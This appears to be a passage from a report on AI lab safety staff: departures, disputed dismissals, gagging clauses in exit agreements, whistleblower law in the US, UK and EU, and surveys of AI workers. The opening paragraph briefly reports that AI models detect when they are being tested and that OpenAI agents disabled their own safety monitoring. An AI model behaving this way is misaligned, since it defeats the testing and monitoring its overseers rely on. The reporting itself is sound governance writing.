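Some of the 2026 warnings contained claims that outsiders could check. Coxon said models now detect when people are testing them, which makes tests less reliable. Anthropic had itself reported such behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. Evidence also soon supported Robinson's claim that failures would continue. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

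Brundage's wish to publish more freely fits an earlier account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares to criticise the company. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. Both men found it hard to do this work inside the company, though Brundage did not blame communications and lobbying staff.

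Forecasts take longer to check. Whether Hitzig's fear about advertising proves justified depends on how OpenAI changes its rules over several years. Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade could remain unresolved until then. Leike's accuracy about chips gives outsiders good reason to trust his account of OpenAI's budget, but little reason to trust anyone's estimate of extinction risk, because such estimates depend on technology nobody has built yet.

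### Ordinary turnover

People routinely leave technology companies. According to SignalFire's 2025 figures, 80% of Anthropic's staff were still at the company two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If Anthropic's staff left at a steady rate consistent with that figure, a workforce of 5,300 would lose about 560 people a year, so a single departure is unremarkable unless the person explains it.

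OpenAI's long-term safety staff left much faster than its employees overall. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That means about 14 had left. At the steady rate implied by OpenAI's 67% retention, only about four would have left in the first eight months of the year.

The estimate came from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who was a critic of OpenAI. He had left four months earlier and did not publish a list, so outsiders can't tell exactly whom he counted. But Goldman named ten of the people who had left, and Kokotajlo makes eleven. Even if he was wrong about several others, the losses were unusually high. The count does not include new hires, so it doesn't show how many people OpenAI had working on safety by then.

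Kokotajlo suspected that the people who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. One of them, the co-founder John Schulman, moved to Anthropic that August and publicly denied that he was leaving because OpenAI gave too little support to alignment research. Several others probably left because their team no longer existed. Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and thought people were individually giving up.

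### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that hires safety researchers and would benefit if they took his advice, but he had warned about the risks of AI long before he founded it.

One argument for leaving is that safety research also helps labs sell their products. Goldman noted that some of the best methods for stopping today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers working on AGI safety. A researcher who wants to slow the competition between labs may therefore be helping one of them compete. Staying can also change people's judgment. Kokotajlo warned that colleagues and financial incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, and he regretted not having left sooner.

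One argument for staying is that researchers need large amounts of computing power to study the most capable models, though Leike's team could not get enough even inside OpenAI. If researchers leave, managers may also replace them with people who worry less about safety, just as Hirschman's railway lost its most demanding customers. Leike told his colleagues he believed they could change OpenAI's culture and that he was counting on them, rather than urging them to leave too.

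Whether employees worried about safety should resign may depend on their jobs. Coxon's work made Anthropic's models more capable, so someone worried about the race would want Coxon to leave. OpenAI, by contrast, lost someone who documented its risks when Robinson left. Bengio's advice is easier to defend for researchers like Coxon than for people like Robinson, unless the safety staff have concluded that managers ignore their work.

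OpenAI's experience in 2024 suggests that safety researchers have little leverage even when many of them leave together. By Kokotajlo's count, the company lost about half of its AGI safety staff. Within weeks of that count, it released o1, a new kind of model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI could manage without the researchers because no American law required it to prove that a model was safe before release. Where a law does require this, a lab would find it much harder to do without the people who run the tests.

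## Dismissals of staff who raised concerns

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who have disputed the company's explanation. Two days later, an essay appeared by David Robinson, who chose when to leave OpenAI and explained his reasons. Most of the evidence about a researcher's dismissal is in private emails and documents, whereas dozens of people could see what the protesters did at the 2024 Nimbus sit-ins in Google's offices.

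### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper warned that training ever larger language models uses a lot of energy, that the models absorb prejudices from unchecked web text, and that their fluent output can mislead people because the models don't understand what they write. Google already used language models in its search engine, so the criticism applied to its main business.

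Google had cleared the paper for submission to a conference, but in November managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had criticised the paper and what they had said. She wrote that she would work out a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed a group of women and allies in the research division, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents changed nothing.

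On 2 December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and said her email to the group was not how a manager should behave. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. Her departure was much closer to a dismissal than a resignation, because even in Dean's account she had offered to agree on a leaving date, and Google chose the date without asking her.

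The reason is harder to establish. Dean said the authors had given the internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that nearly half of Google's papers were submitted for review with a day's notice or less. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. If they were right, Google held Gebru to a rule it often ignored, which suggests it had another reason to stop the paper.

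The conference accepted the paper, and the authors presented it in March 2021. Independent reviewers therefore thought it good enough to publish, though an employer may still have grounds for not wanting its name on a good paper.

A petition asking Google to explain the decision and commit to research integrity gathered 2,695 signatures from Google employees and 4,302 from people outside the company. The employees who signed made up about 2% of Alphabet's workforce of roughly 135,000. Few of them could have seen Gebru's exchange with her managers, but those who had put papers through the same review knew how strict it usually was. The outside signatories, many of them academics, could judge whether this was a normal way to treat research, but they could not judge what had happened inside Google.

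Pichai apologised that Gebru's departure had made some employees question their place at the company, and promised to review how it had happened.

Mitchell then began using automated scripts to search her own work messages for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. In January 2021 Google locked her account, saying that thousands of files had been sent from it to several external accounts. It dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination and speak up about Gebru's firing.

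These accounts are compatible. Mitchell could have broken a security rule because she was collecting evidence against her employer, and Google could have punished the breach more severely for the same reason.

On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced changes based on its review of Gebru's departure. It promised new procedures for sensitive exits and more staff to work on retention, and tied part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals. It also put Marian Croak, a Black engineer and vice president, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, and later said it would make its review of research papers clearer. But it did not publish the findings of the review or reinstate either woman. Two engineers resigned over Gebru's treatment that month, and Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, left in April.

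### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. Aschenbrenner belonged to Sutskever's Superalignment team.

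Aschenbrenner gave his version on a podcast that June. He said he had shared a document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

He had also written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign spies badly inadequate and sent it to some of the directors. He received a warning for this, and said the company later told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised, including with the board, led to his dismissal.

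Since Aschenbrenner admitted sharing the document, the remaining questions are whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for sharing it. OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders cannot answer either question.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The company did not name the researchers or the outside organisation that had allegedly received confidential material.

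The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Catching a model planning something harmful would be harder if a new design moved more of this reasoning into internal numbers that people can't read. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* adopted.

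On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In it, they answered the allegations and rumours they had heard. The table adds the records that could test each answer.

| Allegation or rumour | The researchers' answer | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
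| They leaked news of less monitorable models to The Information | None of them did, and the article harmed their own work | Logs of who opened the relevant documents |
| Korbak had improper contact with METR, an outside evaluator | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | His messages to METR, and the rules in force on each date |
| Balesni shared too much while working with other companies | Directors and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details | The material he shared, and his messages to managers |
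| Wang read an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked | IT requests and email logs |
| They were involved with a shared board-level memo | OpenAI never asked them about it, and the suspicion is mistaken | The memo's history and the investigators' notes |

Wang's answer is the easiest to check. She wrote that the two inboxes appeared together without showing which one a message belonged to, that she clicked on a sensitive email by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI could disprove a false account with a few timestamps, so she took some risk by being so specific. But companies rarely publish evidence about former staff, which made the risk smaller.

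Their answer about the leak is weaker. They argued they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. But someone else with the same aims might have thought publicity would help.

OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, noted that the company gave no more specific reason but said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC, reports that a spokesperson had also described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

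In an internal memo, one of OpenAI's research leaders praised the three researchers' work and said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni thought they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term corporate interests.

The public record shows that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang after an investigation. The researchers themselves say that Korbak communicated closely with METR, Balesni shared material with outsiders, and Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. The dispute is about whether they had permission to do these things, and about whatever else OpenAI believes it found.

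### METR's part

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him, but not in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune, but its comment to TechCrunch about misconduct beyond sharing information with METR implies that the sharing counted against someone.

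An employee in Korbak's position can easily get into trouble without bad intentions. An investigator needs to learn things the company would rather not disclose, such as which warnings its engineers missed. The company also has good reasons to withhold some information, including details of unreleased models and security holes that another attacker could use. If its lawyers want to hold back a document and the technical contact thinks the investigation will be misleading without it, he has to either disobey the company or leave the investigator with incomplete information.

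Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation. If so, Korbak could have broken a rule that was unclear or did not exist when he acted. But uncertainty about the rules is also a reason to ask before sharing, so his messages to his managers matter as much as his messages to METR.

METR could say what it received and whether it had asked for it. Although METR was not a party to the dismissals, it isn't neutral, because it needs access to OpenAI's models and may have promised to keep information confidential. A statement in Korbak's favour could endanger that access, and one against him could discourage employees elsewhere from talking to METR.

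### Three recommendations and the response

The researchers first asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. On 12 September, Altman had publicly promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

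Second, they wanted OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. They argued that companies should not adopt designs that further weaken this ability as long as they rely on it for safety. This promise would be hard to keep if a less readable design turned out to be more capable, which helps explain why Balesni had been working on commitments that several companies would make together.

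Finally, they recommended that OpenAI protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts, and write down how employees may work with those experts.

OpenAI agreed with the recommendations, according to the memo. Agreeing requires little of the company until it has to choose between two designs or hand an auditor an embarrassing document. OpenAI could easily have published rules for outside contact, which would have protected its secrets as well as its employees. It does not appear to have published any by early December.

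There also appears to have been no public reply from the three bodies, no statement from METR about Korbak's conduct, and no lawsuit. Forlini described continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff in the first week, but the dismissals produced no known petition on the scale of the one for Gebru. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still relied on the 9 October statement for the company's side.

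The lack of a petition is poor evidence that colleagues accepted OpenAI's explanation. Anyone who signed one would have been defending people the company had just accused of misconduct, without knowing the details. Gebru's supporters, by contrast, had the paper and several of the emails to argue about.

### Why outsiders struggle to judge these cases

OpenAI can't explain exactly what someone disclosed without disclosing it again, and the researchers would seem to confirm the charge of leaking if they published confidential messages to defend themselves. Lawyers also tell employers to say little about former staff. OpenAI would probably be vague whether its case was strong or weak, so its vagueness doesn't help much in deciding between the two accounts.

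Companies sometimes have to protect another employee's privacy when they explain a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 after she opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders can't assess that accusation from her views on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could hardly publish the full complaint.

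A company may also find a real breach only because it was looking for one. Safety researchers handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so a long enough search through their messages will probably turn up some mistake. OpenAI's account is therefore more credible if a security alert led the company to the three researchers than if managers chose them first and then searched their messages. In the second case, even a proven violation would not rule out retaliation.

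The timing is ambiguous for similar reasons. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC's reporting, noted that all three researchers had posted on X in September in favour of pacing or about safety concerns. But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the company's support, and OpenAI did not dismiss them all, so the posts alone seem unlikely to have been the reason. It is more plausible that managers objected to how closely the three worked with outsiders, which might have been misconduct, an inconvenience to the company, or both.

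The effect on the remaining staff depends mainly on what they believe about the dismissals. An engineer who thinks OpenAI dismissed Korbak for doing his job will hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. An engineer who trusts OpenAI but does not know which rule Korbak broke may hesitate too. A clear rule would remove much of the second engineer's fear, even if OpenAI never reopened the case. If the researchers did betray OpenAI's trust, managers may give safety staff less information in response, which would also make it harder for those staff to notice danger.

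### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The most useful comparison would be with employees who broke the same rules without raising concerns. Suppose that 50 employees shared restricted material without permission in one year, and that ten of them had publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. If the company dismissed three of those ten but only one of the other 40, critics were 12 times as likely to be dismissed for the same offence. That would suggest retaliation even if all four dismissed employees had broken the rules.

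The comparison would have to account for how serious each breach was. Sending a model's design to a competitor does more harm than forwarding a meeting schedule, and the critics might have committed the worse breaches. Gebru's colleagues made a simple version of the comparison when they pointed out how many papers missed the two-week deadline.

Dated records could also show when OpenAI adopted each rule, whether the three had seen it, and whether managers had approved their contacts. An earlier written warning would support the company, while a message from a senior manager encouraging the same conduct would support the researchers. Korbak and colleagues claim that directors and executives encouraged Balesni in this way.

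OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask for these records without making them public. Its members include Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that METR grew out of, so he understands the evaluator's work but also has ties to it. If Balesni discussed his project with directors, some of them may also be witnesses. An outside lawyer who reported to directors with no part in the events would be more credible, if OpenAI published more detailed findings than it did after the WilmerHale review.

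A court could go further and order both sides to produce their messages, which is how Altman's texts from November 2023 became public.

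## Exit agreements, equity and legal protection

Korbak, Wang and Balesni publicly contradicted OpenAI a week after it confirmed their dismissal. Before May 2024, a former employee who did that could have lost all the equity they had earned. OpenAI's exit papers made that equity depend on a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and the promise itself was secret. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees stayed silent because they were content or because they feared losing their equity.

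### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the arrangement in Vox in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. It had five steps.

1. Employees earned profit participation units, which vested over time. The founding documents of the entity that managed the units gave OpenAI wide powers to take them back or block their sale. Altman had signed papers of this kind on 10 April 2023, according to Business Insider.
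2. Someone who resigned received a separation letter. Anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to the Vox passage in Hasnain's online reading notes.
3. A release normally means that a departing employee gives up the right to sue over the job. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause that lasted for life, and the signer could not even admit that the agreement existed, as Futurism reported.
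4. Some people had much less than 60 days. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that the company gave them a week to decide.
5. A person who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised OpenAI, could lose every vested unit.

Companies often pay departing staff extra money in return for a release of legal claims, but OpenAI offered its staff only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. The engineer in the earlier example, who resigns after eighteen months, loses $150,000 in unvested shares. Under an exit agreement like OpenAI's, speaking out afterwards would also have put the engineer's $90,000 in vested shares at risk.

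Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents with both men's signatures. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he was lying. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the separation letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence.

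OpenAI never took anyone's units, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds. If the threat of losing them kept people quiet, the company had no need to take them.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

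He kept the units in the end, but his refusal is still strong evidence that he cared about being free to criticise OpenAI, because the strength of that evidence depends on the loss he expected when he decided. Even if he had thought there was only a one in two chance that the company would cancel the units, he was accepting an expected loss of almost $1 million.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations were mutual.

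Former OpenAI employees still had a duty of confidentiality. A researcher who had left could now call the company reckless without risking their equity, but could not publish the test report that had led them to think so.

### The complaint to the SEC

Some whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The Washington Post published their allegations in July 2024.

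These allegations were legally more serious than the ban on public criticism, because an SEC rule forbids anyone from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. The rule also covers private companies. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements made departing staff waive their right to whistleblower awards.

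OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC rarely confirms that it is investigating a company, so its silence doesn't show whether it found anything.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, even though the company had just promised not to take away people's equity.

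The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

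OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to judge whether the other channels have failed, and an angry employee may decide that sooner than a court would. The signers partly allowed for this by agreeing that people should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) objected that the group offered few specifics. In The New York Times, Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but later that month it acknowledged that it had run a test in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

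The signers answered that confidentiality agreements were exactly what they were complaining about. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Readers still can't tell whether a contract is hiding something alarming or there is nothing to hide. Platformer expected readers to interpret the letter according to what they already thought about AI safety, which is how people should respond to a text with little new information about the danger.

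The signers' claim about contracts was much better supported, because Vox had published the documents. Confidentiality also allowed some kinds of detail. On the same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence. But he was arguing about where the technology was heading, which he could do without describing OpenAI's internal tests.

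### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

DeepMind put its non-disparagement clause in the employment contract, so staff accepted it when they joined, and it bound them for life. Sofia Liguori, who resigned over Google's military work, broke the clause in October 2026 by criticising the company and publishing the contract.

She had been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but the risk of "being sued by Google is different", she told Breese (*'Nice face of the devil'*, 2026). Google's parent company was worth about $3.5 trillion. Unlike OpenAI, it had no known power under this clause to cancel a former employee's shares, so it would have had to go to court. Many people would still keep quiet rather than risk a lawsuit, even one they might win.

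Liguori had also met limits on what she could say inside the company. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), a senior manager refused her request to discuss the Nimbus contract at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" because its rules prohibited aggressive language.

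After she resigned, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reproduced a post in which the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of these terms.

Google gave way in the first week of November, when an executive told British staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving, Breese reported for openDemocracy. New hires would no longer face the restriction after they left, but existing contracts did not change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By 1 December the company was looking to amend those contracts too, Steinhorn reported.

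An amendment would give staff more security than an executive's statement. English courts may hold a company to an executive's promise while people are relying on it, but sometimes let the company withdraw it after reasonable notice. The concession also did not help current employees who wanted to criticise Google and keep their jobs.

Liguori told Steinhorn that no other frontier lab had such a restrictive clause. She may be right, but labs don't routinely publish their contracts, and outsiders learned about OpenAI's and DeepMind's only because someone disclosed them.

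### What American law misses

The United States has no general law that protects private-sector employees who warn of danger. In most states, a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Congress has made exceptions industry by industry, so engineers at nuclear power stations and airlines have federal protection for reporting safety problems, but engineers at AI companies usually don't.

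The Sarbanes-Oxley Act fills part of the gap by protecting staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they report it only to a manager. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026. It could protect an employee who reported a suspicion that the company was misleading investors about a model's dangers. OpenAI's staff can't yet rely on the Act in the same way, because their company is private.

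The Dodd-Frank Act covers private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. The many employees who go to their boss first therefore lack this protection until they also report to the SEC. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites SEC figures showing that three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

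State law may protect employees who raise concerns. California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a manager or the authorities. Judges in most states also recognise a "public policy" exception, under which a company may not dismiss someone for a reason that goes against an important public interest. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn thinks this exception, available in about 45 states, should cover an AI developer with a "valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact", according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*. But courts often require the public interest to be written into a statute or constitution, and an employee could find out whether the exception applied only by suing after being dismissed.

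### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects employees who give some kinds of warnings, even when nobody has broken a rule.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with power over them, or another covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company may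 not punish employees for such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harmed vulnerable users one at a time would not qualify, no matter how many it harmed.

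SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a test it promised there may be breaking the law. Any employee in California who reports the omission to a manager or the authorities could then invoke the state's general whistleblower law, even if they don't work on safety.

The list of recipients matters in the dispute between OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed, because METR, the evaluator Korbak dealt with, is a private nonprofit and not a federal authority. SB 53 would protect Korbak for warning a manager about a grave danger, but it would not obviously protect him for giving METR the same warning, even if it was accurate.

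The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors nationwide, in any role, who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator or Congress, and no employment contract could take away that right. The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour law, and Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

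### British and European rules

British law better protects workers who report dangers that don't involve breaking a rule. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is, or is likely to be, in danger. They needn't identify an offence. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

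DeepMind's clause therefore never had legal force against a proper safety warning, though an employee who read only the contract might not have known that. Google's concession mattered more for people with moral objections, because the act protects information and courts are less likely to treat a moral opinion about a company as information. A researcher who reveals that a targeting model misidentifies civilians has a stronger claim than one who says it is wrong to sell the model to an army.

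The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including former staff, contractors and job applicants. Since August 2026 this protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Workers still have to connect a danger they report to a legal duty, but the AI Act's duties are broad enough that they will often be able to.

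### One engineer, four situations

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives unusually good advice on making a virus more infectious. The company has followed its published framework, and she knows of no law it has broken. She still thinks releasing the model could kill thousands of people.

| Whom she tells | California, safety job | California, other job | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
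| Her manager | SB 53 protects her | Possibly the public policy exception | The 1996 act protects her | EU rules protect her if she reasonably suspects a breach |
| A public authority | SB 53, for the state attorney general or a federal authority | Possibly the public policy exception | The act, if the government has listed that body for the subject | The same as for a manager |
| An outside evaluator | No clear protection | No clear protection | Only under stricter conditions | Only under stricter conditions |
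| A journalist | No clear protection | No clear protection | Only under stricter conditions | Only under stricter conditions |

In California, a safety evaluator should report first to her manager or the attorney general and keep a dated copy of what she reported. An engineer on a product team might do better to describe the finding to a colleague in a safety job, who can report it under SB 53. The law would protect the colleague, but the engineer would still be relying on the public policy exception.

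An AI lab employee in London could raise a concern with her manager, whatever her role. To go to a journalist, she would normally have to believe the information was substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and show that doing so was reasonable. She would usually also need to have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. European rules similarly allow public disclosure mainly when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

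All these laws offer a remedy only after an employer has retaliated. If a company dismissed the Californian evaluator, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule favours employees, but a case can take years, and she would lose her unvested shares on the day she left.

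### How much silence tells an outsider

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a serious safety problem, and that each person who leaves has a 40% chance of saying so publicly if they are free to speak, but only a 5% chance if they could lose their shares for it. Suppose also that nobody complains at a lab without such a problem, and that an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab has one.

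| Silent departures | Chance of a problem if people are free to speak | Chance of a problem if speech is penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 37.5% |

Ten silent departures under the threat provide about as much evidence as one without it. The 0.6% is too low for real cases, because people who leave the same lab don't decide independently. The difference between the columns would remain even after correcting for this, and it applies to everyone who quietly left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024.

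OpenAI's non-disparagement clause did more harm because former staff could not disclose that they had signed it. Outsiders who found their silence reassuring had no way to know that they should discount it.

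## Surveys and counts of AI workers

Most people who work on AI have never signed a petition against their employer or resigned publicly. Contracts that forbid criticism explain some of this silence, but many employees may be content, undecided or too busy. Researchers have tried to learn more by surveying AI workers, interviewing them and counting their protests.

No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of what its staff think of the company's risks, pace or leaders. Existing surveys cover broader groups, and the most detailed date from 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic or ChatGPT existed.

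### Views on military work

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey between mid-September and mid-October 2019. Of those asked about each subject, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

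Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on such work. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to resign. These figures imply that about 74% of all respondents opposed the work at least somewhat.

Far fewer people have actually left. About a dozen resigned from Google over Project Maven, out of more than 4,000 who signed the letter against it. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, so this is an imperfect test of the 31% figure. But resigning is much harder than saying in a survey that you would, and the 31% also includes people who would only threaten to resign.

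Industry staff seemed more relaxed about working with the Pentagon. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at American AI companies. The researchers emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses (4%). Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

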